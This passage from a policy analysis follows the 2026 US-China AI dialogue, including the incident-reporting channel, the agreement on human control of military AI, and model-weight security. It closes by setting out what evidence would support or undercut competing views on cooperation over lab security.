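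Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. Expectations were modest. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, consultant Paul Triolo said the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times'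 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026; Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcements left open which incidents either government would report. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), also identified a disagreement over who would decide whether an incident was serious enough. Stolen weights might qualify, but neither government has said so.

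In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this, and a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

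Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) summarizes their public positions. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government explained how this would work. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

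None of these accounts mentions the security of labs or model weights, though officials may have raised it privately. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks. But Chinese uses the same word, 安全, for safety and security, so he may not have meant protecting labs.

Bessent's remarks after the summit suggest that lab security may not be Washington's main concern about Chinese AI. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to keep their lead. Better security at Chinese labs would not take those models away from attackers who already have them.

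### What would count against each view

If the sceptics are right, the dialogue will stay on subjects such as incidents, testing and military use. Neither government will admit the other's assessors to its leading labs, and both will rely on their own spies. The 2026 talks fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it, because governments that hoped to cooperate on lab security later would probably also start with easier subjects. The sceptics would be wrong if either government gave up something valuable because of the other's finding, for example by licensing chip sales to a lab that the other had certified. Praise for each other's labs would not count, because a government can offer it without giving anything up.

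Supporters of narrow recognition should expect the governments to start by making the theft of model weights by criminals a reportable incident. After that, they might agree on minimum protections and exchange short reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The case for narrow recognition would be weaker if several more rounds of talks failed to produce even a definition of a reportable theft. Evidence that a government had concealed a major theft by criminals while the channel was working would weaken it more, because the two countries' interests should be closest on such thefts.

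Joint verification warrants funding for shared hardware and for trials at sites that neither government considers sensitive. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to break the devices. Joint verification would look unrealistic if experts could still break the devices after years of work, or if neither government would let the other count chips even at an ordinary commercial data centre. Even successful trials might support only limits on training and use, without letting either government confirm that a lab's weights were secure.

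Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which may be the dialogue's next test. A written definition of a reportable incident that covered the theft of model weights would be modest evidence for narrow recognition. Another general promise to keep talking would be consistent with all three views.
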